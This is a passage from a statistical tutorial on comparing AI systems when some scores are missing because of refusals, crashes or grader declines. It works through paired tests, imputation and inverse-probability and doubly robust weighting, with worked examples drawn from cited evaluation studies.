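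Some grading failures produce a wrong score instead of a missing one, so a count of missing scores would not reveal them. Zhou (2026) ran two scoring programs on the same answers from two Qwen3 models to MATH-500 and got accuracies about 20 points apart. Part of the gap came from extracting the answers, but more of it came from deciding whether two mathematical expressions were equal, a step where a program can mark a correct answer as incorrect. The old Hugging Face program also made this kind of mistake, for example by treating 1/3 and 0.333333 as different answers.

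### Graders that decline

A language model used as a grader can also refuse. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 models as graders on four tasks. One task was to choose which of two passages from medical papers about COVID-19 better answered a question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined about a quarter of these requests, Claude Opus 4.7 declined 5.1%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none, although all three saw identical prompts. Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude that the verdicts are not missing at random, and warn that sensitive topics are the most likely to drop out of an evaluation.

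Sonnet also returned many replies that the software couldn't parse. Its 1,000 requests produced 583 usable verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 unreadable replies. Counting the refusals as format errors would put its format error rate at 41.7%, but the rate among requests it didn't refuse was 22.4%. The distinction matters because clearer instructions may fix a format problem but not a refusal. The unreadable share was 32.7% under one set of wordings and 12.2% under the other, and some of the wordings did not tell the grader to reply with only the letter A or B.

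If one grader scores both systems and declines a question regardless of what the answers contain, both systems lose the same question. This does not produce extra false positives when the systems are interchangeable. The same can't be assumed if the grader's decision depends on the answer. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that rewording the instruction can change whether a grader responds, so a grader could plausibly score one system's answer and decline a more explicit one from the other.

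### What matching can fix

The political study by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues shows how much missing answers can move an estimate. They asked the same questions on behalf of users described as liberal and users described as conservative, and measured how far apart the model's ratings were. Since a system includes its prompt, this amounts to a paired comparison of two systems. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a usable rating for only 59% of the prompts, even after retries. Most of the other responses were general overviews of the issue without a rating, and allowing longer answers didn't help. Ratings were missing for 47% of prompts with a conservative user and 37% with a liberal user.

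The liberal–conservative gap was 1.06 points on the five-point scale across all of Gemini's ratings. It was 0.90 across matched cases, where the same question and user profile had a rating under both descriptions. The paper calls 1.06 the "complete-case" estimate, but the complete-pairs test corresponds to 0.90, because 1.06 compares averages over two different sets of questions.

Matching removes that mismatch. It can't show what the gap would have been on the questions without a rating, so Macmillan-Scott and colleagues left Gemini out of this part of their analysis. For most other models, matching made little difference. Llama 3.1 8B lost a quarter of its cases, yet its estimate only went from 0.468 to 0.460. Similarly, when Bellibatlu and colleagues kept only the 187 of 250 medical questions that all three Claude graders answered under both wordings, no grader's score changed by more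 than 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1. These comparisons are reassuring only about the questions they included, and the other 63 medical questions could still be different.

### Checks an evaluator can run

A sensible start is to count each system's missing scores by topic, prompt length and cause. For timeouts, system B's running time on a task is a useful guide to the task's length, since A's is cut off at the limit. If A's missing rate varies between groups by more than expected by chance, the scores are not MCAR.

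The next step is to check whether the gap between the systems also varies between those groups. This check is most needed where many pairs are missing, but it has less power there because few pairs remain. In the earlier example, A was 8 points behind on biology and 2 points ahead on everything else. With only 50 biology pairs remaining, the standard error of the biology gap is about 6 points, and the test would miss the 10-point difference between biology and the other questions about two times in three.

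The half-observed pairs offer another check. An evaluator can compare B's accuracy on the questions that A missed with its accuracy on the questions that A answered. A large difference shows that A's missing questions are unusual. It doesn't show that the gap between the systems is unusual on them, as four of the earlier examples illustrate:

| Why A's scores are missing | Bias in A's favour | B's accuracy where A is missing | B's accuracy on complete pairs |
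|---|---|---|---|
| A refuses hard questions; its lead is the same on hard and easy ones | 0 points | 60% | 78.8% |
| A refuses biology questions, where it is weaker than B | 1.4 points | 70% | 79.4% |
| Half of A's wrong answers are missing; scores have a correlation of 0.5 | 6.2 points | 35% | 76.2% |
| Half of A's wrong answers are missing; scores are independent | 12.4 points | 70% | 70% |

The check signals a problem in the first example, where there is no bias, and misses the bias in the last, where it is largest. It works well in the third example, where the correlation is typical of real systems. A clear warning from the check is therefore a good reason to investigate, but the lack of one is only modest evidence that there is no bias.

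The most informative check is to obtain some of the missing scores. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues retried the prompts that models had refused. The answers that Claude Haiku 5.5 gave only on a retry had a liberal–conservative gap of 0.472, compared with 0.615 for all its usable answers. This suggests that the gap was somewhat smaller for prompts it tended to refuse. The gap could differ again for prompts it refused every time.

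An evaluator could also rerun refused questions in a different harness. On SpatialBench-Verified, moving Fable from Pi to Claude Code would yield answers for roughly a third of the benchmark that was lost under Pi. A model in a new harness is technically a different system, so these scores can help estimate the missing ones but can't replace them.

### Why no check can rule out MNAR

In the last example in the table, A is right on 700 of 1,000 questions, wrong on 150 and unscored on 150, and B's accuracy is 70% in all three groups. If A's missing scores are also spread evenly over every topic and prompt length, no check on the recorded scores will show a problem.

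In that example the missing scores are all zeros and the systems are equally good. But a random outage that destroyed 150 of A's scores could have left the same data. A's accuracy would then be about 82.4% on the missing questions too, and its lead on the complete pairs would be a fair estimate.

The spreadsheet of scores is identical in the two cases, so any test that uses only the spreadsheet gives the same result for both and can't distinguish MCAR from MNAR here. Recording more features doesn't solve the problem, because missing scores can still differ from observed ones among questions with identical records. Only information from elsewhere can help, such as a server log that shows an outage, a rerun with a longer time limit, or knowledge of what triggers the classifier.

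### Why a low missing rate isn't enough

Missing scores can matter even when there are few of them, because they may be concentrated in one topic. GPT-6 Luna refused only 2.4% of the prompts in the political study on its first attempt, but it refused 17% of those about abortion. If two systems differ mainly on one topic, the overall rate is a poor guide to how many of the relevant scores are missing.

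A few missing scores can also change the result substantially when two systems rarely disagree. Suppose that out of 1,000 questions, only A is right on 20, only B is right on 8, and the systems agree on the rest. The t-test gives a p-value of about 0.02. If B crashed on 6 of the 20 questions that only A got right, and the evaluator drops those 6, the counts become 14 and 8 and the p-value rises to about 0.20. Only 0.6% of the questions are missing, which is about the same as the error rate that Segato measured with no resource limit.

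## Does using the half-observed pairs, or filling in scores, make the test valid?

When system A refuses 150 biology questions, the complete-pairs test discards system B's scores on them. Tests for partially paired data use those scores as they are, while imputation fills in system A's missing scores. Most of these methods assume that scores are missing completely at random (MCAR). If they are, the complete-pairs test is already valid, and the extra scores only add precision. When refusals depend on the question, these methods can be more biased than dropping the incomplete pairs.

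### A t-test that uses every score

The simplest of these tests compares A's average over all the questions on which A has a score with B's average over all the questions on which B has one. Derrick, Russ and colleagues (2017), in *Test Statistics for the Comparison of Means for Two Samples*, give this statistic for it:

t = (mean(A) − mean(B)) / √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B − 2 r s_A s_B n_c / (n_A n_B))

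Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of scores for systems A and B, s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of those scores, n_c is the number of complete pairs, and r is the correlation between the systems' scores on the complete pairs. The last term under the root accounts for the questions that both averages include. The formula gives the paired t-test when every question is a complete pair, and Welch's test, which compares two independent groups, when none is.

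The degrees of freedom also lie between those of the two tests. With h half-observed pairs, they are

(n_c − 1) + (γ − n_c + 1) × h / (h + 2n_c)

where γ is Welch's formula, (v_A + v_B)² / (v_A²/(n_A − 1) + v_B²/(n_B − 1)), with v_A = s_A²/n_A and v_B = s_B²/n_B.

Derrick and colleagues' example uses exam marks for 16 students. Eight took both Mathematical Statistics and Operational Research, two took only the first, and six took only the second. The averages are 63.3 and 75.8, the variances are 263.8 and 179.9, and r is 0.366. The standard error is √(26.4 + 12.8 − 9.1), or 5.49, so t is −12.5 / 5.49 = −2.28. With 10.4 degrees of freedom, p is 0.045. A paired t-test on the eight complete pairs gives a p of 0.056.

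The smaller p-value relies on the MCAR assumption, which is doubtful here because students choose their modules. In Mathematical Statistics, the two students who took only that module averaged 83.5, while the eight who took both averaged 58.3. Students who took only Operational Research also did better in it than those who took both, averaging 81.3 compared with 71.6.

### How much precision the extra scores add

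In a typical AI evaluation, using the half-observed pairs improves precision only slightly. Suppose a network failure destroys 150 of A's scores at random in the worked example with 1,000 questions, and the remaining scores follow the same pattern as before. The complete-pairs test has a standard error of 1.528 points. Including B's 150 unpaired scores reduces it to 1.524.

The spare scores make B's average more precise, but they also make the two sets of questions less alike, so less of the shared difficulty cancels. If only one system has missing scores and both have the same variance s², then

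variance with complete pairs − variance with all scores = s² × (1 − 2r) × (1/n_c − 1/n)

The extra scores therefore help only when the correlation is below 0.5. With 150 of 1,000 scores missing, they make the standard error about 2% smaller at a correlation of 0.3 and about 5% larger at 0.7. Anthropic gives a correlation range of 0.3 to 0.7 for frontier models.

Derrick and colleagues found much larger gains in their simulations. They simulated normally distributed scores, with 5 to 500 complete pairs and 5 to 500 unpaired scores for each system, and ran each of 24,192 scenarios 10,000 times. The statistic above had a false-positive rate between 2.5% and 7.5% in every scenario. At a correlation of 0.5, with equal variances and equal numbers of unpaired scores, it detected a gap of half a standard deviation 86% of the time on average, compared with 69% for the complete-pairs test. But these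 averages include cases with 5 complete pairs and 500 unpaired scores per system, which would be very unusual in an AI evaluation. The missing scores were MCAR in every scenario.

### Combining two separate comparisons

Other tests analyse the complete pairs and the half-observed pairs separately, then combine the results. An optimal pooled t-test estimates the gap from each group and averages the two estimates, with weights that minimise the variance. If the estimates have variances V₁ for the complete pairs and V₂ for the half-observed pairs, the complete pairs get a weight of V₂ / (V₁ + V₂). Suppose that in the worked example each system loses a random 50 scores, on different questions. The 900 complete pairs then get 97% of the weight, and the standard error falls from 1.48 points with the complete pairs alone to 1.46.

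Amro and Pauly (2016), in *Permuting Incomplete Paired Data*, combine test statistics instead of estimates:

T = √a × T₁ + √(1 − a) × T₂

T₁ is the paired t statistic on the complete pairs, and T₂ is Welch's statistic on the half-observed ones. They suggest a = 2n_c / (n + n_c), where n counts both kinds of pair. To get a p-value, the evaluator:

1. Swaps the two scores at random within each complete pair.
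2. Pools the half-observed scores and shuffles them between the systems.
3. Recalculates T, and repeats all three steps about 1,000 times.
4. Compares the original T with the shuffled values.

With 10 or 30 complete pairs and 10 unpaired scores for each system, the false-positive rate was close to 5% for most kinds of data. For strongly skewed data it was too high, and so were the rates of the competing tests.

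Amro and Pauly's test needs half-observed pairs in both directions, so it can't be used when only A refuses questions. If both systems refuse questions, T₂ compares A's scores on the questions B refused with B's scores on the questions A refused. For example, if A refuses biology and B refuses chemistry, T₂ compares A's chemistry scores with B's biology scores. Amro and Pauly note that the test can still be valid when the half-observed scores have different averages from the complete ones, but for a joint null hypothesis that the two systems' averages are equal in both groups. A rejection would then not show that the systems differ in overall accuracy.

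*Multiplication-Combination Tests for Incomplete Paired Data* (Amro, Konietschke and Pauly, 2018) describes a method that rejects the null hypothesis only if separate tests on the complete and half-observed pairs both reject it, at significance levels that multiply to 0.05. With 900 complete pairs out of 1,000, one of the paper's rules sets the levels at about 0.07 and 0.74. The method can remain valid under some departures from MCAR, but each test must still be valid for the null hypothesis.

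Guo and Yuan (2017), in *A comparative review of methods for comparing means using partially paired data*, used simulations to compare nine methods, including the paired t-test, the optimal pooled t-test, multiple imputation and mixed models. For moderate samples, they favour a maximum-likelihood test if the data are normally distributed and the optimal pooled t-test if they aren't, and report well-controlled false-positive rates. For small samples, they recommend the optimal pooled t-test when both variables have missing values, but the ordinary paired t-test when only one does.

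Using the half-observed pairs does not always increase power. *Analyzing partially paired data* (Qi, Yan and Tian, 2020) analytically compared the paired t-test with methods that pool p-values from the complete and half-observed pairs. Pooling was not always more powerful, because it gives some weight to the comparison based on half-observed pairs, which may be very noisy. When few scores are missing, an evaluator loses little by ignoring those pairs.

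### Mixed models

A linear mixed model describes each score as the system's average plus an effect for the question plus noise. The question effect is the same for both systems, which accounts for the pairing. The software fits the model to every available score. In *Participant-reported recovery-related outcomes during routine community mental health support*, for example, the paired analysis of one questionnaire used 100 complete pairs, while the mixed model used 246 scores from 146 people.

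For two systems with no missing scores, the mixed model gives the same result as the paired t-test. Mandujano Reyes extends the mixed model to more systems and to questions grouped by subject, and applies it to six small language models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. The first version of the mixed model had an effect for each subject but none for each question, and the standard error of the gap between two systems was 1.57 points, about what an unpaired test gives. Adding the question effect reduced it to 1.30, close to the paired test's 1.28. Evaluators who leave out the question effect lose most of the benefit of pairing.

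Mandujano Reyes' method also covers "unbalanced" designs, but "unbalanced" here means that some subjects have more questions than others. All six models answered every question, so the results don't show how well the method works when models refuse to answer.

When A's score is missing, a mixed model uses B's score on the same question as a clue to its difficulty. A test devised by Little, which Amro and colleagues describe in their paper on missingness in a single arm, does this with a regression:

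estimated mean of A = mean of A on complete pairs + b × (mean of B on all questions − mean of B on complete pairs)

where b is the slope when A's scores are regressed on B's. If B did worse on the questions that A missed, the formula lowers A's estimated average. A mixed model makes nearly the same adjustment when the two systems' scores are about equally variable.

### Why the extra scores can add bias

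The table below compares three estimates of the gap when only A has missing scores. Each figure is the expected error in A's favour, in percentage points. The figures for the two kinds of refusal apply when the systems disagree on 20% of the complete pairs.

| Why A's scores are missing | Complete pairs | All scores, simple averages | Regression on B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random network failure | 0 | 0 | 0 |
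| Evaluator skips A on half of the questions B got right | 8.1 | −8.1 | 0 |
| A refuses hard questions; its lead is the same on hard and easy ones | 0 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| A refuses biology, where it is weaker than B | 1.4 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Half of A's wrong answers are missing | 6.2 | 12.4 | 9.9 |

In the second row, A is expensive to run, so the evaluator runs it on every question that B got wrong but only a random half of those that B got right. Both systems are 70% accurate, with a correlation of 0.5. The scores are missing at random (MAR), because the chance that A's score is missing depends only on B's observed score. The complete pairs contain too many of B's mistakes, which makes A look better than B. Simple averages make A look worse, because they compare A on these harder questions with B on all of them. The regression removes the bias completely.

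The complete-pairs test does best in the last three rows. When A refuses hard questions, dropping the incomplete pairs removes those questions for both systems. The partially overlapping t-test puts B's scores on them back, so it compares A on mostly easy questions with B on all questions. If A and B had the same accuracy on easy questions and the same accuracy on hard ones, the partially overlapping test would give a false positive about 44% of the time with 1,000 questions, while the complete-pairs test would stay at 5%. In the biology example, using B's unpaired scores raises the false-positive rate from 15% to about 45%.

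The biology refusals are also MAR, but they depend on the subject, and the regression fails because it uses only B's score. Likelihood-based methods, including mixed models, can handle MAR data if the model includes whatever determines which scores are missing and describes the scores correctly. Here the evaluator would have to add the subject to the model, let the gap differ between subjects, and average over the original mix of 800 general and 200 biology questions. The expected gap is then (800 × 2 − 200 × 8) / 1,000 = 0, the correct value. Weighting can make a similar correction.

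No such correction is available in the last row, where the scores are missing not at random (MNAR). B's score gives some information about which of A's answers were wrong, but not enough to make the correction.

Interchangeable systems are again an exception. Their half-observed pairs don't favour either system, because A's scores where B's are missing have the same distribution as B's scores where A's are missing.

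Amro and colleagues developed three bootstrap tests, which estimate the p-value from simulated data, for cases where only one system has missing scores. The tests combine the gap on the complete pairs with a second gap, between B's average on the half-observed pairs and A's average on the complete ones. If A refuses hard questions, the second gap compares B on hard questions with A on mostly easy ones. With 1,000 questions, the tests would then nearly always reject, even if the systems were equally good.

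In their simulations, the test they recommend had a false-positive rate of 4.4% to 5.4% under MAR, with 30 pairs of normally distributed scores and equal variances. But the MAR pattern was mild. A score was missing 15% of the time when its partner was unusually high or low, and 30% of the time otherwise. High and low scores dropped out equally often, so this barely changed the averages. In the same setting, Little's test had a false-positive rate of about 5% to 6% at most correlations, but 12.6% at a correlation of 0.9.

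### Filling in each score once

In single imputation, an evaluator fills each gap with one estimate of the score the system would have had, then runs the ordinary paired t-test. Zero-scoring also fills each gap with one value, but it changes the target difference.

Even if the filled-in values are right on average, the standard error is too small. The t-test treats guesses as real observations, so it uses too large an n. The guesses also vary less than real scores would. Suppose that a random 500 of A's 1,000 scores are missing in the worked example, and the evaluator fills them either with A's average or with A's expected score given B's:

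| What the evaluator does | Standard error from the formula | True standard error | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops the incomplete pairs | 1.99 points | 1.99 points | 5% |
| Fills in A's average | 1.43 points | 1.98 points | 16% |
| Fills in a prediction from B's score | 1.13 points | 1.85 points | 23% |

Filling in missing scores with predictions estimates the gap more accurately than filling them in with the average, but it gives a less reliable p-value. The predictions make the filled-in differences look very consistent, so the formula understates the uncertainty even more.

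### Filling in each score several times

Multiple imputation adds the missing uncertainty back. The evaluator draws each missing score at random from its predicted distribution, which for right-or-wrong scores means a 0 or a 1, and repeats this to make several complete data sets. The prediction model's parameters should also vary between data sets, because they are estimates too. The evaluator then calculates the gap and its standard error in each data set and combines them with Rubin's rule:

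total variance = W + (1 + 1/m) × V

where m is the number of data sets, W is the average squared standard error, and V is the variance of the m estimated gaps. W measures the uncertainty that would remain if every score were known, and V measures the uncertainty about the missing ones. The 1/m allows for using only a limited number of data sets.

Suppose that 250 of A's scores are missing and five filled-in data sets give gaps of 3.2, 4.9, 3.8, 4.6 and 3.5 points. The mean gap is 4.0 points and V is 0.525. If each standard error is 1.41, W is 1.99, so the total variance is 1.99 + 1.2 × 0.525 = 2.62. The standard error is then 1.62 and t is 2.47. Treating one filled-in data set as real would give a t of about 2.84 for the same four-point gap.

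Rubin's rule works only if the draws vary as much as they should. Ramosaj, Amro and Pauly (2018), in *A cautionary tale on using imputation methods for inference in matched pairs*, ran the paired t-test after four kinds of multiple imputation. Each simulated data set had 10 complete pairs and 10 unpaired scores for each of the two groups, all MCAR. They used five imputations and 10,000 simulation runs, and compared the results with Amro and Pauly's permutation test. For normally distributed scores with equal variances, they found:

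| Method | False positives, correlation 0.5 | False positives, correlation 0.9 | Power, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation test without imputation | 5.2% | 5.1% | 43.9% |
| Random forest, run repeatedly | 26.0% | 30.2% | 70.3% |
| Random forest with random draws | 8.5% | 4.8% | 46.3% |
| Predictive mean matching | 4.8% | 3.6% | 34.5% |
| Linear model with random draws | 3.9% | 3.8% | 30.2% |

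Power here is the chance of detecting a gap of half a standard deviation. A random forest predicts by averaging many decision trees. Predictive mean matching fills in a missing score by copying a real one from a case with a similar prediction.

The repeated random forest predicted the missing values most accurately of the four, but had by far the most false positives. It fills in averages, so its five data sets are too similar and V is too small. Its high power is therefore no advantage. Its false-positive rate was still 11% to 16% even with more than 1,500 pairs. The linear model kept the rate below 5% in the small samples shown here, but detected real gaps less often than the permutation test.

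Ramosaj and colleagues also deleted values at random from complete genetic data on 112 breast cancer patients. For the gene TP53, the p-value for the difference between tumour and normal tissue was 0.153 with all the data. With the incomplete data, it was 0.011 after repeated random-forest imputation and 0.054 using the permutation test.

These simulations test whether imputation gives the right standard error when scores are MCAR. When scores are missing in other patterns, imputation can also give the wrong gap. If an evaluator fills in A's missing scores with a linear model that uses only B's scores, the expected bias is the same as in the regression column of the earlier table, including 2.3 points for the biology refusals. Imputing separately within each subject would remove that bias, although A's 150 missing biology scores would then be estimated from only 50 observed ones. It would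 not help when half of A's wrong answers are missing, because the model would be fitted to observed answers, which are right more often than A's answers overall.

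## Can weighting correct for missing scores?

Weighting can correct a comparison if the evaluator has recorded whatever links the missing scores to the gap between the systems. In the biology example, system A's refusals leave complete pairs of scores for only 50 of the 200 biology questions. Those 50 are typical of all 200, so the evaluator can count each as four questions.

This relies on the scores being missing at random (MAR) given the recorded features. If x stands for a question's features, such as its subject and length, the estimate needs

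E[D given x and R = 1] = E[D given x]

In words, among questions with the same features, the average gap is the same whether or not the pair is complete.

### Restoring the mix of topics

The simplest version is the stratified estimator. The evaluator sorts the questions into groups, averages D over the complete pairs in each group, and weights each average by the group's share of all the questions:

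estimate = Σ (n_g / n) × mean of D on the complete pairs in group g

where n_g is the number of questions in group g, complete or not. In the biology example, the expected estimate is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 8 = 0, the correct value, instead of +1.4 points.

The correction costs some precision. If c_g is the number of complete pairs in group g, the standard error is

√(Σ (n_g / n)² × variance of D in group g / c_g)

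Suppose the variance of D is 0.2 in both groups, which is about right if the systems disagree on a fifth of the questions. The standard error of the weighted estimate is then 1.41 percentage points with no missing scores and 1.79 with the refusals. Half of the estimate's variance now comes from the 50 biology pairs. Weighting is still worth it here, because bias brings the typical error of the complete-pairs estimate to about 2.1 points, even though its standard error is only 1.5 points.

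### Weighting by the chance of a score

Grouping becomes awkward when there are many features, because some groups end up with no complete pairs. Inverse-probability weighting uses a single number for each question instead: π(x), the probability that a question with features x gives a complete pair. Each complete pair gets a weight of 1/π(x):

estimate = Σ (R × D / π(x)) / Σ (R / π(x))

In the biology example, π is 1 for general questions and 0.25 for biology questions, so the weights are 1 and 4. These weights give the same result as the stratified estimator.

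This works because a fraction π(x) of the questions with features x remain, and each counts 1/π(x) times, so together they count as much as the whole group would have.

*Demystifying Double Robustness* (Kang and Schafer, 2007) traces the idea to a 1952 method for surveys. Survey designers choose the probabilities, and AI evaluators sometimes do too. In the earlier example, the evaluator skipped system A on a random half of the questions that system B got right. The probabilities are therefore exactly 0.5 for the questions B got right and 1 for the rest, so weights of 2 and 1 remove the 8.1-point bias. When scores are missing because of refusals or crashes, the evaluator has to estimate the probabilities, usually with a logistic regression of R on the features.

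### Why one wrong model can be harmless

An evaluator can instead predict D from the features, using the complete pairs, and average the predictions over all the questions. Call the prediction m(x). This fails if the prediction model is wrong, just as weighting fails if the model for π is wrong. The doubly robust estimator combines them:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ [m(x) + R × (D − m(x)) / π(x)]

The first term is the average prediction, and the second is a correction based on the prediction errors on complete pairs. If the prediction model is right, those errors average zero at every x, so the correction is zero on average whatever the weights are. If the weights are right, the weighted errors estimate the average prediction error across all the questions, so adding the correction removes the bias.

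The biology example shows both cases. Suppose the evaluator uses the correct weights but ignores the subject when predicting, so the predicted gap is +1.4 points for every question. That is 0.6 points too low on general questions and 9.4 points too high on biology. The correction is (800 × 0.6 − 50 × 4 × 9.4) / 1,000 = −1.4 points, which brings the estimate to zero. If instead the predictions are right (+2 and −8) but every pair gets the same weight, the average prediction is already correct and the correction is zero. If both the weights and the predictions ignore the subject, the estimate is +1.4 points, the same as with no correction.

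With two slightly wrong models, the bias is the average of

(π − estimated π) × (true mean of D − m) / estimated π

The doubly robust estimate's error is often small because it comes from multiplying the two errors together. Suppose the evaluator estimates π for biology as 0.30 when it is really 0.25, and predicts a biology gap of −6 points when it is really −8. Weighting alone would be off by about 0.3 points and prediction alone by 0.4, but the doubly robust estimate would be off by less than 0.1.

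The division by the estimated π can cause trouble, however. Kang and Schafer simulated a population with a true average of 210, in which half of the values were missing and the observed half averaged 200. They compared several methods using correct models and using plausible wrong ones, whose predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of the correct models. With samples of 1,000, the typical errors (root mean square) were:

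| Method | Correct models | Wrong models |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-probability weighting | 1.8 | 12.1 |
| Five groups with similar estimated π | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Prediction alone | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Doubly robust | 1.2 | 157.2 |

The figure of 157.2 comes from a few samples in which some weights were enormous. The median error was 5.3, still worse than the other methods' median errors. Kang and Schafer conclude that "two wrong models are not better than one", at least in some settings.

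In *Comment*, a reply to the paper, Tsiatis and Davidian (2007) object that one could just as easily construct an example in which prediction alone fails badly. Prediction did well in the paper's example because the pattern in the observed data happened to extend to the region where data were scarce. They suggest a hybrid that uses predictions where π is very small and the doubly robust formula elsewhere.

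An evaluator who adjusts only for subject can avoid most of these difficulties. With a few large subject groups, the evaluator can estimate π and the average D separately in each, and all three methods then give the same answer. The choice of method matters when the evaluator adjusts for many features, or for continuous ones such as prompt length.

### Getting a p-value

The ordinary t formula divides sd(D) by the square root of the number of pairs, which is right only when every pair has the same weight. Copying each biology pair four times and running the usual test would give the correct estimate, but the software would treat the 200 copies as independent questions and report a standard error of 1.41 points instead of 1.79. The false-positive rate would be about 12%.

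The evaluator can instead calculate an adjusted difference for every question, including those with missing scores:

adjusted difference = m(x) + R × (D − m(x)) / π(x)

For an incomplete pair, the adjusted difference is just the prediction. The mean of the adjusted differences is the doubly robust estimate. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the adjusted differences divided by √n, where n is the total number of questions. The evaluator divides the estimate by its standard error to get a z statistic and compares it with the normal distribution. In the biology example, this method also gives a standard error of 1.79 points.

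Tsiatis and Davidian explain that this works because, in large samples, the estimate behaves like an average of independent contributions, one per question, so the variance of the contributions determines the variance of the estimate. If both models are right, how the evaluator fitted them makes no difference in large samples. If only one is right, the simple standard error can be wrong, and the bootstrap is safer. The evaluator resamples the questions, refits both models and recalculates the estimate, repeating these steps many times.

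Here is one possible set of results for the biology example:

| | Complete pairs | Only A right | Only B right | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 800 | 96 | 64 | +4 points |
| Biology | 50 | 3 | 7 | −8 points |

The complete-pairs test gives a gap of 28 / 850, or 3.3 points, with a p-value of about 0.03. The stratified estimate is 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 points, with a standard error of 1.8 points, so z is 0.9 and p is about 0.37.

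### Ratings that come in clusters

Human ratings of chatbots have gaps too, because people skip some answers. The ratings also come in clusters, since one conversation can contain many messages. Zeng, Arbour and colleagues (2025) study the doubly robust estimator for such ratings in *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation*. They estimate an average rating, but the same formula applies to an average difference.

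Their main theorem says that with enough independent conversations, the estimate is approximately normally distributed around the true average, so the usual confidence intervals work. It requires the following:

- Ratings are MAR, and every message has some chance of a rating.
- No single conversation makes up much of the data.
- The researcher fits the two models on separate data.
- The models' errors, multiplied together, are small compared with the standard error.

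The standard error depends on the number of messages when messages within a conversation are nearly unrelated, and on the number of conversations when they are nearly identical. To account for this similarity, the researcher calculates a clustered standard error from the adjusted values.

Zeng and colleagues tried the method on OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations in which people rated messages for quality, creativity, humor and toxicity. They hid some ratings in the cleaned data, which had 81,937 messages in 9,808 conversations, and compared each estimate with the true average. Averages of the remaining ratings were biased, and their 95% intervals missed the true average. The doubly robust estimates were closer. For humor, an interval that treated messages as independent still missed the true average, but the wider interval that allowed for clusters contained it.

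This result is encouraging, but Zeng and colleagues hid existing ratings with a logistic model based on each message's text and role, then gave the estimator the same information, so MAR was true by construction. Real raters may skip a message for reasons that its text doesn't reveal. In a separate simulation, the mean squared error was about 0.06 when at least one model was right and 2.6 when both were wrong, slightly worse than the 2.1 from a wrong prediction model alone.

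In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), a language model rates every answer, people rate a sample, and the model's ratings serve as the predictions m(x). *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) extends the approach to human ratings from an unrepresentative sample. Both need an answer for the language model to rate, so they can help when a human rating is missing but not when a system has refused to answer.

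### A real comparison that weighting didn't change

*MIRROR* (Jason Wang, 2026) applies weighting to a paired comparison with many missing scores. MIRROR is a benchmark that tests whether models act on what they know about their own weaknesses. In one experiment, 16 models worked on tasks with two components from different domains. In the baseline condition, the model decided for itself whether to answer, use a tool or ask for help. In the other condition, an external program decided, based on the domains in which the model had earlier done badly. The two conditions count as two systems that attempt the same tasks. The main measure was how often a model went ahead on a component from one of its weak domains and got it wrong.

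API failures affected 28.02% of the task components. Wang's checks indicated that the missing scores were not missing completely at random (MCAR), so the paper reports the result under several treatments:

| Treatment of missing scores | Failure rate, baseline | Failure rate, external control | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 64.5% | 18.9% | 72.9% |
| Inverse-probability weighting | 64.6% | 18.9% | 72.9% |
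| Counted as wrong | 70.6% | 34.9% | 55.5% |
| Allowed to be MNAR, within limits | – | – | 12.3% to 77.8% |

(The reductions are somewhat larger than the average rates imply, probably because they are averages of each model's own reduction.)

Weighting can only remove bias that comes from the features used to build the weights. If the weights barely change the result, those features were only weakly related either to which scores were missing or to the size of the reduction. The missing answers could still differ from observed ones with the same features, so we can't conclude from the first two rows that the missing scores did no harm.

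In an earlier example, two equally good systems have independent scores, and half of A's wrong answers are missing, spread evenly over every topic. Each topic loses 15% of its pairs, so every complete pair gets the same weight. The weighted estimate therefore equals the unweighted one, and both are off by 12.4 points.

The last two rows of the MIRROR table are more informative about this kind of bias because they change the assumption about what the missing answers would have been. External control still reduced failures in both rows, but the reduction could be much smaller than 72.9%.

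### Topics with nothing to reweight

Weighting also needs overlap: every kind of question in the target must have some chance of producing a complete pair. Sun and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014), in *On Inverse Probability Weighting for Nonmonotone Missing at Random Data*, state the requirement as a minimum probability above zero. The estimate becomes unreliable well before the probability reaches zero, as the biology example shows when the classifier blocks more questions:

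| Biology pairs left, out of 200 | Weight of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1.4 points |
| 50 | 4 | 1.8 points |
| 20 | 10 | 2.4 points |
| 5 | 40 | 4.2 points |
| 0 | – | No estimate |

With five pairs left, the evaluator may not notice the problem. If the systems disagree on a fifth of biology questions, there is a 33% chance that they agree on all five. If they do, the estimated variance for biology is zero, and the formula gives an overall standard error of about 1.3 points, smaller than with no missing scores.

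When no biology pairs are left, software for inverse-probability weighting may still return a number, but it will be the gap on general questions alone, because there are no biology pairs to weight. One warning sign is that the weights add up to 800 instead of 1,000, the number of questions. An evaluator can check this total quickly but should also count the complete pairs in each topic.

Refusals can leave very little overlap between the tasks a model has scores for and those it doesn't. LatchBio found that Claude Fable 5.1 refused every long biology task, so no weighting scheme could recover its score on long tasks. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco et al., 2026) tested models on 203 life-science tasks at three levels. Claude Fable 5 had scores for 63.3% of the data-preparation tasks and 56.9% of the analysis tasks, but for only 2 of the 22 hypothesis-generation tasks (9.1%). Its score at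 that level was 76.1, compared with 72.8 for the best ranked model. Giving those two tasks a weight of 11 each would not make them a reliable guide to the other 20.

Huang and colleagues left Fable out of the ranking because its coverage was incomplete. They added a separate entry that used Claude Opus 5's results for the tasks Fable refused. This entry measures the product-with-fallback target, which needs no assumptions about how Fable would have done on those tasks.

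An evaluator who wants to compare the models themselves could drop the refused topic from the target and report a result for the remaining topics only. Another option is to merge the topic with a similar one, such as biology with chemistry, which assumes that the gap between the systems is the same in both. Using a prediction model to extrapolate to a topic with no complete pairs requires a similar assumption. The evaluator could also try to obtain a few of the missing scores, for example through approved access to a version without the safeguards. Scores for even 20 randomly chosen biology questions would provide some complete pairs to weight.

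### When either system's score can be missing

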